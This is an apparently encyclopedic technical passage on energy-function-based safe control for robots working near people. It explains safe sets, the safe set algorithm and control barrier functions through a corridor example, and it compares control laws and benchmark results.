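# Energy-Function-Based Safe Control for Robots Near People

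## Robots, people and safe sets

Energy-function-based safe control is a family of methods for keeping a robot from colliding with the people around it. Many times a second, a small program between the robot's planner and its motors computes one number, the energy function, from the positions and speeds of the robot and the person. If the planner's command would let that number rise too far, the program changes the command. *Designing Robot Behavior in Human-Robot Interactions* (Liu, 2017) applies such methods to robot arms working beside people, to guided vehicles and to automated cars.

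Liu distinguishes two ways to keep people safe: designing the hardware and low-level control so that a collision does little harm, and moving the robot so that it avoids the collision. Energy functions are used for the second. Conventionally, a robot avoids collisions by slowing down whenever somebody is near, which reduces productivity. Energy-function methods are meant to interfere less often.

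The word "safety" has a narrow meaning in this field. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces it to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on the correctness of computer programs, where safety means that bad things do not happen and liveness means that good things eventually do. A robot that stays parked in a corner is safe in this sense, so a proof of safety does not show that the robot will ever finish its job.

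### A robot and a person on a line

Suppose a robot rolls along a straight corridor and a person walks toward it. The gap between them must never fall below 0.5 m. The robot controls only its acceleration, up to 2.5 m/s² forward or backward, so it needs at least 0.4 s to stop from 1 m/s.

The state of a system is a list of numbers describing its present condition in enough detail to predict, given the future commands, what happens next. Here the four numbers are the robot's position and velocity and the person's position and velocity. Control engineers write this list as x and call it the joint state because it covers both the robot and the person. It can be pictured as a point on a map that moves as they move. A full map would need four dimensions, but two are enough for the corridor, with the gap on one axis and the closing speed (the rate at which the gap shrinks) on the other.

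The control input, u, is the quantity that the robot's computer sets. In this case it is the robot's acceleration, which can range from −2.5 to +2.5.

The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes. Most of the literature assumes the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state x and u is the control input. The drift, f(x), is how the state would change with zero input, and g(x) gives the input's effect on each component of the state. Engineers call such a system control-affine because the input is only multiplied by g(x) and added to the drift. For a boat on a river, f is the current at the boat's position, g is the direction in which the engine pushes, and u is the throttle. Doubling the throttle doubles the push and leaves the current unchanged.

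For the corridor, write p_R and v_R for the robot's position and velocity, p_H and v_H for the person's, and a_H for whatever acceleration the robot's designer expects of the person in that state. With the list in the order (p_R, v_R, p_H, v_H), the two terms are

f(x) = (v_R, 0, v_H, a_H) and g(x) = (0, 1, 0, 0).

Both positions change at the current velocities, and the lever acts directly on only one of the four entries. Pandya, Wei and Liu (2023), in *Multimodal Safe Control for Human-Robot Interaction*, note that any control system can be put in control-affine form by treating the rate of change of the old input as a new input. In this form, the safety condition becomes a linear inequality in u, which a computer can handle within one control cycle.

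The reference control is the command the robot would carry out if safety were no concern. It may come from a path planner, a learned policy or a person with a joystick. For the robot in the corridor, it might be "hold 1 m/s until the loading bay". In *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions* (Wei and Liu, 2019), the robot executes the reference control when the environment is safe, and a safety algorithm modifies it otherwise. This last-stage component is usually called a safety filter. According to the survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), such filters are independent of the policy that generates the command, so an engineer can place one behind a policy that hasn't been shown to be safe.

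### Why the present distance is not enough

The simplest filter, which measures the gap and steps in when it reaches 0.5 m, would act too late. Suppose the robot is moving at 1 m/s toward a person standing still 0.6 m away. The gap is still 10 cm above the limit, but full braking from speed v takes v²/(2 × 2.5) metres, which is 0.2 m at 1 m/s, so the robot would stop 0.4 m from the person. No command available in that state could keep the gap at 0.5 m or more.

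The robot has less margin when the person is walking. If we assume for now that the person's velocity is constant, the robot has to cancel the whole closing speed, reversing if necessary, and the gap keeps shrinking until it does.

| Closing speed | Time to cancel it at 2.5 m/s² | Gap lost meanwhile | Smallest gap at which full braking still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.2 s | 0.05 m | 0.55 m |
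| 1.0 m/s | 0.4 s | 0.20 m | 0.70 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.6 s | 0.45 m | 0.95 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.8 s | 0.80 m | 1.30 m |

A robot moving at 1 m/s and a person walking slowly toward it at 1 m/s approach each other at 2 m/s. They need to be 1.30 m apart when braking begins, more than twice the distance named in the rule. Derajić (2026) writes in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that mobile robots in general can be some distance from an obstacle and already be unable to avoid it, because of their speed, their orientation or something moving nearby.

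*Safety-critical control for autonomous systems* (Cohen, Molnar and Ames, 2024) therefore distinguishes two sets of states that are easy to confuse. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no rule at this instant. In the corridor, these are the states with a gap of at least 0.5 m, which lie to one side of a straight line on the map. The safe set lies within the constraint set and contains only states from which the controller can keep obeying the rule. Its edge on the map is a curve that starts at 0.5 m and bends away from the straight line as the closing speed grows. In the states between the line and the curve, the gap is still at least 0.5 m, but the controller can no longer prevent it from shrinking below that.

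The gap between the two sets comes from the braking delay. Distance depends on positions, but the lever acts on acceleration, so it cannot change the closing speed instantly. If the robot could set its velocity at will, Cohen and colleagues' objection would disappear and the 0.5 m line could serve as the edge of the safe set.

A safe set is useful when it is forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the set never leaves it. Imagine an arrow at each point on the edge of the set, showing which way the state is moving. If every arrow points inward or runs along the edge, the state cannot get out. Mitio Nagumo proved a precise version of this in the 1940s. In the form that Ames and colleagues give, for a set with a smooth edge, the condition on the arrows is both necessary and sufficient.

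The corridor passes this test. On its curved edge, the gap minus w²/5 equals 0.5 m, where w is the closing speed. Under full braking, the gap shrinks at the rate w, and w²/5 shrinks at the rate (2w/5) × 2.5, which is also w. Their difference therefore stays constant, and the state moves along the edge until the closing speed is zero and the gap is exactly 0.5 m. If the lever stayed at zero, the state would cross the edge, so the corridor is invariant only with a suitable controller. A set that some controller can make invariant is called controlled invariant.

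A given rule allows many safe sets, some larger than others. If the designer assumed braking of only 1 m/s², a robot moving at 1 m/s would have to start braking 1.0 m from a standing person, even if 0.7 m would have been enough. This smaller safe set is also forward invariant under the right controller, but the controller would interrupt the robot more often. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) therefore favours a safe set as large as possible, and uses the term "viability kernel" for the largest one that the machine's limits permit.

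### One number for danger

The energy function, φ, takes the joint state and returns a single number that measures danger. The state is inside the safe set when φ is zero or below, and outside it when φ is positive. On the map, φ is like the height of the ground. The fence runs along the contour at height zero, and the controller keeps the state on the low side.

*Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires the designer to ensure in advance that low-energy states are safe and that there is always a feasible command that lowers the energy. In the corridor, a function of the gap alone does not meet the second requirement, so φ must also depend on the closing speed.

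The name "energy function" is an analogy with physical systems that settle down as they lose energy, but φ does not measure kinetic energy. A heavy robot backing away from a person at 2 m/s has high kinetic energy and a low φ. If the robot is at rest and a person walking toward it at 1 m/s has come within 0.6 m, φ is positive even though the robot has no kinetic energy, because even at full acceleration backward it cannot keep the gap from shrinking to 0.4 m.

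Liu and others who work with the safe set algorithm call the same quantity a safety index. The literature on control barrier functions instead uses h = −φ, so a state is safe when h is zero or above. Requiring that h not fall too fast is the same as requiring that φ not rise too fast.

In 1986 Oussama Khatib introduced potential fields, in which each obstacle exerts a computed repulsion that grows as the robot approaches, while the goal exerts a pull. Barrier certificates followed in the 2000s. These are functions used to prove that a system whose controller is already fixed never enters an unsafe region. In 2014 two groups published methods that use such a function to choose the robot's commands. Changliu Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka published the safe set algorithm, which they designed for human-robot interaction, and Aaron Ames and colleagues published control barrier functions. In *Comparative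 Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields* (2020), Singletary, Klingebiel and colleagues proved that a repulsive potential can always be turned into a control barrier function for a robot that sets its velocity directly, but that the converse does not hold. When they simulated a robot passing two obstacles, it got stuck or oscillated at some settings of the potential field, but did neither at any setting they tried for the barrier function.

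Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the main alternative, computes every state from which the worst possible behaviour of the other party could force a collision. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. An energy function takes less computation to obtain because it only has to satisfy a condition on its own rate of change, but the safe set it describes is generally smaller than the largest one possible.

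### The half the robot does not control

Pandya and colleagues write the joint state as x = [x_R, x_H], the robot's part followed by the person's, and in their dynamics the term g has a zero in the person's row. The corridor has the same structure, since u acts on the robot's velocity and on nothing else. Liu works out what follows for the energy function. By the chain rule, its rate of change splits into a robot part and a human part:

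φ̇ = (∂φ/∂x_R) ẋ_R + (∂φ/∂x_H) ẋ_H.

The robot's computer can calculate the robot part and influence it through u. The human part contains ẋ_H, the person's motion over the next moment, which the designer has to make an assumption about.

The table above assumes that the person keeps a constant velocity. Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s toward a person who is standing still 1.0 m away. The robot needs 0.70 m, so the state is well inside the safe set and the filter does not change the reference control. The person then steps toward the robot and reaches 1 m/s almost at once. The closing speed rises to 2 m/s, and the robot now needs 1.30 m but has only 1.0 m. It brakes as hard as it can and reverses, but the gap still shrinks to 0.2 m. The arithmetic was right and the motors followed the filter's commands, but the person's change in speed violated the constant-velocity assumption.

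Liu's safety principle requires the robot to keep the safe set invariant under almost all human behaviour. The designer can ignore behaviour of negligible probability, but someone has to decide which behaviour that includes. The robot controls only its own part of the joint state, so any guarantee about its distance from a person also depends on assumptions about how the person will behave.

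## Building the energy function from a distance rule

A safety requirement for a robot near people usually begins as a rule about distance, such as "keep at least 0.5 m away". With d for the gap between robot and person and d_min for the smallest gap allowed, the rule becomes

φ₀ = d_min − d,

which is zero or below whenever the robot obeys the rule. This function describes the constraint set, whose edge was the straight line on the corridor map. The designer has to turn it into a φ whose zero contour encloses a safe set.

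### Why the command has no effect on the distance rule

A filter keeps an energy function low by limiting its rate of change. For φ₀, that rate is φ̇₀ = −ḋ, the closing speed w. The robot in the corridor sets its acceleration, which does not appear in w. Full braking and full throttle therefore give the same φ̇₀ at this instant, so a limit on φ̇₀ cannot distinguish a good command from a bad one.

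The command first appears in the second derivative, φ̈₀ = u − a_H, where u is the robot's acceleration and a_H is the person's. The number of differentiations needed to reach the command is called the relative degree. It is one if the command sets the robot's velocity, two if it sets acceleration, and three if it sets jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

### Adding the closing speed

Liu and Tomizuka's 2014 safe set algorithm adds derivatives of φ₀ to the distance rule until the command appears in the rate of change of the sum. For a robot that sets its acceleration, one derivative is enough. Wei and Liu use the resulting function in their benchmark of safe controllers and credit it to the 2014 paper:

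φ = d_min² − d² − kḋ.

The first two terms restate the distance rule. Both distances are positive, so d_min² − d² has the same sign as d_min − d, and squaring changes only how steeply φ rises as d shrinks. The last term, −kḋ, equals kw, so it raises φ while the robot and person approach each other and lowers φ while they separate. The positive constant k sets how much extra distance a given closing speed requires. On the contour φ = 0, the distance is √(d_min² + kw), so a faster approach requires more distance.

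In the corridor, the rate of change of this function is

φ̇ = 2dw + k(u − a_H).

The robot's command now appears in φ̇, multiplied by k. Pandya and Liu (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction*, include the derivative term for this reason. They also add a positive constant ρ to φ, which moves the zero contour outward. ρ compensates for a real controller acting in discrete time steps, and they make it larger when the person's motion is less certain.

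If the robot starts with d ≥ d_min, keeping φ ≤ 0 from then on ensures that d never falls below d_min, even though φ no longer measures distance alone. Over any period from the start, the gap may be smallest at the beginning, partway through or at the end. If it is smallest at the beginning, it is at least d_min by assumption. If it is smallest partway through, the gap has just stopped shrinking, so ḋ = 0 and φ reduces to d_min² − d², which is at or below zero only if d ≥ d_min. If it is smallest at the end because the gap is still shrinking, −kḋ is positive, so φ ≤ 0 requires d > d_min.

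The condition on the starting gap is necessary because φ can be negative even when the robot is too close to the person. With k = 1, a robot 0.3 m from a person and backing away at 1 m/s breaks the 0.5 m rule but has φ = 0.25 − 0.09 − 1 = −0.84. The safe set is therefore the overlap of the sets where φ ≤ 0 and φ₀ ≤ 0.

Liu and Tomizuka stated their rule for any relative degree. The designer adds as many derivatives as the robot needs and chooses coefficients k₁, k₂, … so that all roots of 1 + k₁s + k₂s² + … are negative real numbers. With a single derivative, the root is −1/k, so any positive k works. The condition on the roots prevents overshoot because, if φ₀ + kφ̇₀ stays at zero, φ₀ approaches zero like e^(−t/k) and never crosses it.

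Chen, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *Safety Index Synthesis with State-dependent Control Space*, found that the 2014 proof of invariance relied on an unproved assumption about which states the controlled robot can reach. They proved the result without that assumption for indices built from the unsquared φ₀. They work backward through a chain of functions, each equal to the previous one plus a positive multiple of the previous one's derivative. If one function stays at or below zero, the previous one cannot cross zero from the safe side. The proof assumes that φ₀ is smooth, but the distance to a human body has kinks, for example when the nearest point jumps from the hand to the shoulder. Chen and colleagues leave such cases to later work.

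They also claim that a robot which starts outside the safe set returns to it in finite time if φ falls at a rate of at least η whenever φ ≥ 0. Under that condition, φ reaches zero within φ(0)/η seconds, where φ(0) is its starting value. The guarantee for the last step, from φ ≤ 0 back to d ≥ d_min, is weaker. The inequality used there, φ̇₀ ≤ −φ₀/k, by itself guarantees only that the violation shrinks exponentially, not that it ends in finite time.

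Liu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Safe Interactive Industrial Robots Using Jerk-Based Safe Set Algorithm*, applied the general rule to a six-joint FANUC arm whose interface accepts only motion with bounded jerk. The relative degree is three, so their function has one more term:

φ = d_min² − d² − λ₁ḋ − λ₂d̈.

They set λ₁ = 3, λ₂ = 1 and d_min = 5 cm. The roots of 1 + 3s + s² are about −0.38 and −2.62, so the condition holds. They modelled the person as moving at constant velocity.

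### High-order barrier functions

The literature on control barrier functions solved the same problem with what it calls exponential or high-order barrier functions. Wei Xiao and Calin Belta published the high-order version in 2019. In the sign convention used here, the designer starts from φ₀, forms ψ = φ̇₀ + αφ₀ with α > 0, and then limits how fast ψ may rise. If α = 1/k, multiplying ψ by k gives

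φ₀ + kφ̇₀ = d_min − d − kḋ,

which is the safe set algorithm's function without the squares. With the same constants, the two methods therefore draw the same safe set. Carnegie Mellon University's *Research Overview*, from Liu's laboratory, describes the safety index as a nonlinear variant of high-order barrier functions.

The remaining difference is in how the control law limits the function's rate of change. High-order barrier functions tie the limit to the function's current value, so the state may come to rest on the edge of the safe set. The safe set algorithm requires a fixed decrease η as soon as φ reaches zero. Chen and colleagues consider their version more restrictive at the edge, but it also covers robots that start outside the set. Neither construction ensures that the robot is strong enough to carry out the command. Cohen and colleagues list verifying this condition among the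 open difficulties of high-order barrier functions.

### What the motors can deliver

Zhao, He and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safety Index Synthesis via Sum-of-Squares Programming* that the original guarantee assumes unbounded control inputs. With unlimited acceleration, the term ku can outweigh everything else in φ̇. Real motors have limits, and for some values of k, φ rises at some states on the edge of the supposed safe set even under full braking. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Persistently Feasible Robust Safe Control by Safety Index Synthesis*, call an index persistently feasible if every state has an available command that satisfies the constraint.

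The corridor shows how this property can fail. Let d_min be 0.5 m, the braking limit 2.5 m/s² and the required decrease η = 0.1, and suppose that the person does not accelerate. Full braking gives φ̇ = 2dw − 2.5k, so the robot can meet the constraint only if

2dw ≤ 2.5k − 0.1.

With k = 1, the right-hand side is 2.4. At a closing speed of 1 m/s, the contour φ = 0 lies at d = √1.25 ≈ 1.12 m and the left-hand side is 2.24, so the robot can satisfy the condition. At 1.6 m/s, the contour lies at 1.36 m and the left-hand side is 4.35, so φ still rises at a rate of about 1.85 under full braking. With k = 1, the robot can satisfy the condition on the contour only at closing speeds up to about 1.05 m/s.

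Raising k helps because the braking term grows in proportion to k, while the gap on the contour grows only with the square root of k. Industrial standards assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, so even a parked robot can face that closing speed. To cover it, k has to be about 2.85, and the filter then intervenes at about 2.2 m. The table gives the smallest workable k for several top closing speeds.

| Top closing speed covered | Smallest k | Gap where φ = 0 at that speed | Gap that full braking needs at that speed | Gap where φ = 0 at 0.5 m/s |
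|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.90 | 1.07 m | 0.70 m | 0.84 m |
| 1.6 m/s | 2.85 | 2.19 m | 1.01 m | 1.29 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 5.32 | 3.30 m | 1.30 m | 1.71 m |
| 2.6 m/s | 11.4 | 5.47 m | 1.85 m | 2.44 m |

Choosing k therefore means assuming a maximum closing speed between robot and person. A designer who picks k = 1 because it works well in trials has assumed a maximum of 1.05 m/s, perhaps without noticing. A cautious assumption makes the filter act earlier than necessary in every slower encounter. If k covers 2.6 m/s, a robot and a person approaching each other at 0.5 m/s trigger the filter at 2.44 m, although braking from 0.55 m would be enough.

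The filter intervenes early partly because of the squared terms. The gap needed for braking, 0.5 + w²/5, hardly changes at low speeds and then grows quickly, while the contour of the squared function rises steeply at first and then flattens. With the unsquared form d_min − d − kḋ and k = 0.68, the robot can meet the constraint up to 1.6 m/s, and the filter intervenes at 1.59 m instead of 2.19 m. The best form of φ depends on the robot, which is one reason researchers now search over its shape as well as its coefficients.

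A robot can still stop at a safe distance when the constraint is infeasible. With k = 1, a closing speed of 1.6 m/s and a gap of 1.36 m, full braking stops the approach at 0.85 m. However, the proof no longer holds because no command satisfies the constraint, and the robot's behaviour depends on how its software handles that case. At higher speeds, the robot can also come too close. At 2.5 m/s, the contour for k = 1 lies at 1.66 m, but the robot needs 1.75 m to stop.

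### Hand-derived rules

In the corridor, the worst state on the contour is the one with the highest closing speed, so we can find k with basic algebra. For an arm or a turning vehicle, the contour contains infinitely many states and the worst one is hard to find. Safety index synthesis is the search for a persistently feasible φ.

For simple robots, the designer can solve the problem by hand. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* does so for mobile robots on a flat floor, treating the robot and obstacles as circles. The designer puts bounds on the relative speed, acceleration and turning rate directly into the index. Because the bounds are relative, they include the motion of whatever the robot is avoiding. The rule also assumes that each combination of acceleration and turning rate within the bounds can be produced by some command. The paper proves that a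 suitable command always exists under these assumptions.

Such rules are difficult to extend to other machines. Yao, Wei and Liu (2021), in *Safe Control of Arbitrary Nonlinear Systems using Dynamic Extension*, treat robots whose dynamics are not control-affine. Converting them to control-affine form raises the relative degree by one, so φ needs another derivative term. They derive explicit conditions on that term's coefficient for control-affine systems, but could not find a practical condition for general nonlinear systems. There, they search for settings that minimize the number of sampled states with no safe command.

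The FANUC arm is a similar case. Liu and colleagues stated the condition that λ₁ and λ₂ must meet under the jerk limits, but checked it only on sampled states. The index they used in their experiments with people is therefore unproven for the states between the samples.

### Algebraic proofs

Sum-of-squares programming can check all the states at once. Zhao and colleagues define a bad state as one that lies on φ = 0, respects the robot's joint limits, and has no available command that lowers φ. A solver then searches for an identity in which these conditions, multiplied by non-negative weights and added to a sum of squares, equal −1. At a bad state, every term would be zero or positive, so the total could not be −1. Finding the identity therefore proves that no bad state exists.

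The smallest example is a single link that swings between 60° and 120° beside a wall. The distance rule is φ₀ = cos θ − 0.5, where θ is the joint angle, and the index is φ = cos θ − 0.5 − k sin θ · θ̇. The method works only with polynomials, so it replaces sin θ and cos θ with two new variables whose squares add up to 1. The solver searches for k and the weights together.

They then tested arms with two to fourteen joints, moving in a plane beside a fixed wall. From 1,000 random starting points, the solver found an index 99.5% of the time for two joints, 91.6% for ten and only 34.7% for fourteen. The average computing time stayed below half a second. Every index it found worked in simulations where the reference control pushed the arm toward the wall. In a separate test on a simple vehicle, the solver found coefficients as low as 1.0001. The hand-derived rule requires a coefficient above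 1, so the method need not be more cautious than that rule.

A failed search does not prove that no valid index exists, because Zhao and colleagues allow only constant weights and a valid index may need more complicated ones. The search also grows quickly with the number of motors. Whether a motor should push forward or backward to lower φ depends on the state, so n motors can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about a billion for a humanoid with 30 motors. Each combination needs its own identity. The arm study needed only n identities because it treated the joints as independent.

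Chen and colleagues extended the method to motor limits that change with the state. For example, a walking robot at top speed cannot accelerate forward. On a simulated vehicle, ten runs took about 25 seconds each and all gave k = 0.01, with no violations once the vehicle had entered the safe set. k was this small because the modelled vehicle could reach any permitted velocity within one time step of 0.01 s, so it needed almost no stopping distance. Chen and colleagues name scalability as a limitation, since computation grows exponentially with both the number of motors and the number of limits on the state.

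### Samples with a margin

Wei and colleagues prove feasibility from a finite set of samples. They require every sampled state to satisfy the constraint with slack at least as large as the most the constraint can change between that sample and any state near it. They calculate this maximum change from bounds on how fast φ and the dynamics vary. If all samples pass, all the states between them satisfy the constraint too. The method cannot show that no valid index exists, since an evolutionary algorithm proposes the candidates and may miss a good one.

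The test robot was a two-joint arm beside a wall, with an uncertain mass in its second link. Each possible mass gives a slightly different constraint, so infinitely many constraints apply in every state. Convex semi-infinite programming solves the problem for a few constraints, finds the one that the solution violates most, adds it and solves again. The same procedure also computes the robot's command during operation.

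Wei and colleagues sampled 250,000 states and found that many had no safe command under a hand-tuned index with a velocity coefficient of 0.2. After the search changed the shape of the function and raised the coefficient to 2.15, every sampled state had a safe command. The arm has four state variables, so 250,000 samples cover about 22 values of each. Sampling the twelve state variables of a six-joint arm at the same spacing would take more than 10¹⁶ samples.

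### Larger robots and the state of the art in 2026

Ideally, one would compute the largest possible safe set directly, without having to choose a formula. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this as difficult for nonlinear systems with input limits. Progress has been rapid for one special class of systems, those whose dynamics preserve an ordering of the states from better to worse. In *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems*, Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues (2026) computed invariant sets for such systems on three-dimensional grids with a billion cells in under 50 milliseconds, which is fast enough to recompute the set while the robot is moving. The corridor has such an ordering, since a smaller gap and a higher closing speed are always worse. An arm reaching around a person generally does not, because moving a joint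 one way can bring the hand closer to the person and the elbow further away.

Neural networks can represent φ for larger robots. According to Carnegie Mellon University, its researchers trained the first neural safety index that works beyond ten dimensions. They used an adversarial method in which one part of the program looks for states where no command keeps the robot safe, and the other changes the network to remove them. The robots were less cautious than with hand-designed formulas, but the method doesn't guarantee safety because the search may miss such a state. Proving that none remains is a separate problem. Cohen and colleagues warn that the lack of a guarantee may rule out learned functions for systems that need rigorous certification.

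*Whole-Body Safe Control of Robotic Systems with Koopman Neural Dynamics* (2026) keeps a formula with a few adjustable parameters and learns the robot's dynamics instead. A neural network finds coordinates in which the motion is approximately linear. Adversarial training then adjusts the formula's parameters against the worst states it can find, so that a safe command remains available within the motor limits. For each state, the program only has to check the extreme combinations of motor commands, because φ̇ is linear in the command and therefore reaches its minimum at one of them. A proof would also have to account for the error in the learned dynamics.

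Another approach is to design the energy function φ for a much simpler model than the full robot, such as a point that sets its own velocity, and use a second controller to make the real robot follow the safe velocity. For such a model, the distance rule itself can serve as φ. Cohen and colleagues describe applications to drones, robot arms and legged robots. Guaranteeing safety for the full robot requires a separate proof that it follows the commanded velocity closely enough. That proof must account for the motor limits, since a robot that cannot brake as fast as the simple model will overshoot.

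## The control law that keeps the energy function low

If φ is persistently feasible, every state has a command that satisfies the safety constraint. The robot's computer must still find such a command in each control cycle, and it should change the reference control no more than necessary.

### One control step

In the simulator that Wei and Liu built for their 2019 comparison, each cycle begins with a Kalman filter estimating the state of the robot and its surroundings by combining noisy measurements with a prediction of the motion. The program then finds the closest points on the robot and the obstacle and computes φ from their distance and closing speed.

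Next it computes the gradient ∇φ, which lists how much φ would change with a small change in each entry of the state. Combining the gradient with the dynamics gives the rate of change of φ:

φ̇ = ∇φᵀ(f(x) + g(x)u) = L_fφ + L_gφ·u.

L_fφ is the rate at which φ would change with zero input. L_gφ has one entry for each motor and gives the effect of that motor's command on the rate. The safety constraint is

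L_fφ + L_gφ·u ≤ ξ,

where ξ is the fastest rise in φ that the designer allows in this state. If ξ is negative, φ must fall. Once the state is known, L_fφ and L_gφ are ordinary numbers, so the inequality cuts the space of commands along a flat boundary, with allowed commands on one side and forbidden ones on the other.

The filter looks for the allowed command nearest to the reference control u_ref:

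minimize ‖u − u_ref‖² subject to L_fφ + L_gφ·u ≤ ξ.

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints. With one constraint and no motor limits, the solution is a formula. If u_ref satisfies the constraint, the robot executes it unchanged. Otherwise the filter moves it straight to the boundary:

u = u_ref − [(L_fφ + L_gφ·u_ref − ξ) / ‖L_gφ‖²] L_gφᵀ.

The expression in round brackets is the amount by which the reference control breaks the constraint. (Programmers should take the test for applying the correction from the conference version of Wei and Liu's paper. The extended version reverses an inequality there, although its own proof uses the correct one.)

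In the corridor, L_gφ is k and L_fφ is 2dw − k·a_H. This example uses k = 2.85, which covers closing speeds up to 1.6 m/s, and requires φ to decrease at a rate of at least 0.1. A robot moving at 1 m/s toward a person standing still reaches φ = 0 at a gap of 1.76 m, where L_fφ is 3.52. The reference control is to hold 1 m/s, so u_ref = 0. The constraint 3.52 + 2.85u ≤ −0.1 requires u ≤ −1.27, so the robot brakes at 1.27 m/s², about half of what its motors can deliver. If it could also accelerate sideways, the filter would not change the sideways command, because that command has no effect on φ̇ when the person is straight ahead.

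Wei and Liu call the part of the command along L_gφ the safety component and the rest the efficiency component. The filter can weight the motors unequally when it measures the distance between commands. On an arm with more joints than its task needs, a suitable weighting could let the elbow move away from an obstacle while the hand continues along its path.

Motor limits add more inequalities, and the projected command may violate one of them. Most systems therefore pass the whole problem to a numerical solver. In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) run such a solver 2,000 times a second on a humanoid with 33 joints.

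### Why φ stays at or below zero

Control barrier functions use ξ = λφ, where λ is a negative constant. Suppose that φ̇ ≤ λφ holds at every moment. The product φ·e^(−λt) then has the rate of change e^(−λt)(φ̇ − λφ), which is never positive, so the product never exceeds its starting value. Therefore

φ(t) ≤ φ(0)·e^(λt).

If φ(0) is zero or below, φ stays there. If the robot starts outside the safe set, φ shrinks toward zero exponentially.

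The safe set algorithm uses ξ = −η whenever φ ≥ 0, where η is the required rate of decrease. If φ started at or below zero and later became positive, there would be a last moment before then when it was exactly zero. From that moment φ would have to fall at a rate of at least η, so it could not have become positive. The command jumps when the constraint switches on, which complicates this argument because the usual theorems about differential equations assume a controller without jumps. In practice, a robot whose planner keeps steering it toward a person may alternate rapidly between the reference control and the corrected one.

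Both arguments work only if every state has a feasible command, the value of φ̇ (which includes the person's motion) is correct, and the constraint holds at every instant.

### Five control laws

Wei and Liu showed that four older methods can be written in the same form. Each method changes the reference control only along L_gφ, but the methods differ in how large the change is and when they make it. The potential field method fits this form only after an approximation, because it computes a force in Cartesian space and then converts it into motor commands. Wei and Liu also added a fifth law, the sublevel safe set algorithm, which combines two of the four.

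| Method | When it acts | Size of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Potential field | φ ≥ 0 | A repulsive push proportional to the gradient of φ in ordinary space |
| Sliding mode | φ ≥ 0 | A fixed multiple of L_gφ, large enough to make φ fall |
| Safe set algorithm | φ ≥ 0 | The smallest that achieves φ̇ ≤ −η |
| Barrier function method | Always | The smallest that achieves φ̇ ≤ λφ |
| Sublevel safe set | φ ≥ 0 | The smallest that achieves φ̇ ≤ λφ |

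The potential field and sliding mode methods add a correction to the reference control without solving an optimization problem. They add it even if the reference control alone would have lowered φ, so they may change a command that was safe.

As the robot in the corridor approaches the standing person at 1 m/s, the safe set algorithm starts braking when the gap is 1.76 m, at 1.27 m/s². With λ = −1 per second, the barrier function method starts very gently at 3.02 m and brakes harder as the gap closes. With λ = −5 per second, it starts at 1.97 m. The sublevel safe set algorithm also starts at 1.76 m, but at that point it requires only that φ stop rising. If φ becomes positive, it requires φ to fall.

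How cautiously the designer has drawn the safe set determines which behaviour delays the robot less. If the set is large, the robot seldom reaches its edge, so a law that acts only there seldom interferes. If the set is small, the robot is at the edge much of the time, and the safe set algorithm imposes the same strong requirement however slight the violation.

### The 2019 benchmark

Wei and Liu tested the five laws on four simulated robots: a ball that sets its acceleration in two dimensions, a wheeled robot that sets its acceleration and turning rate, a two-joint arm and a four-joint arm. All used the 2014 index with squared distances. A ball moving from goal to goal represented the person. To make it move like a human, they asked three people to steer it through 100 goals and trained a model to imitate them. They then ran each law on the same 40 scenarios of 30 seconds each, at 20 control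 steps a second.

The efficiency score counted the goals the robot reached. The safety score penalized the robot for approaching within a set distance, more heavily the closer it got. As printed, the formula also gives points back when the robot moves away, so a retreat largely cancels the penalty for an alarming approach. A third, more easily interpreted score is the highest efficiency each law reached without a collision.

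| Method | Ball | Wheeled robot | Two-joint arm | Four-joint arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sublevel safe set | 7.23 | 3.13 | 0.96 | 5.23 |
| Barrier function method | 6.07 | 2.73 | 0.37 | 2.53 |
| Safe set algorithm | 5.17 | 2.37 | collision | 4.53 |
| Sliding mode | 5.37 | 3.23 | 0.39 | 5.83 |
| Potential field | 2.50 | collision | 0.03 | 4.10 |

The sublevel safe set algorithm had the best average score and ranked first or second on every robot. Sliding mode scored best on the wheeled robot and the four-joint arm, which Wei and Liu had not expected. They searched over d_min, k and each law's own constant, so the scores reflect each law's performance when well tuned.

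Wei and Liu had the simulated person ignore the robot, partly so that every control law would face identical conditions and partly because a controller should not rely on the person to avoid a collision. When they let the simulated person react, the trade-off between safety and efficiency disappeared in the results they show for the two-joint arm, because the person made room. Testing a filter only with cooperative people may therefore overstate how well it works.

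*SPARK* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the same five laws on a simulated Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid. The robot had to reach targets among floating spheres, which moved at random in four of the eight tasks. A trial succeeded if the robot reached its target in time without a collision. The average success rate across the tasks was 92% for the sublevel safe set algorithm, 90% for the safe set algorithm, 86% for sliding mode, 80% for the barrier function method and 65% for potential fields.

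The ranking changed from task to task. With the whole body moving among 50 moving spheres, the barrier function method succeeded in 85% of trials and sliding mode in 47%. In the harder task with moving spheres and a fixed base, the barrier function method succeeded in 48% and sliding mode in 95%. Potential fields did worst overall in both studies, but designers have little basis in either study for choosing among the other four methods without testing them on the robot in question.

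No control law succeeded in every trial of every task, although each has a proof of invariance under certain assumptions. Several of those assumptions fail on real robots, regardless of what the person does.

### Sampling and delay

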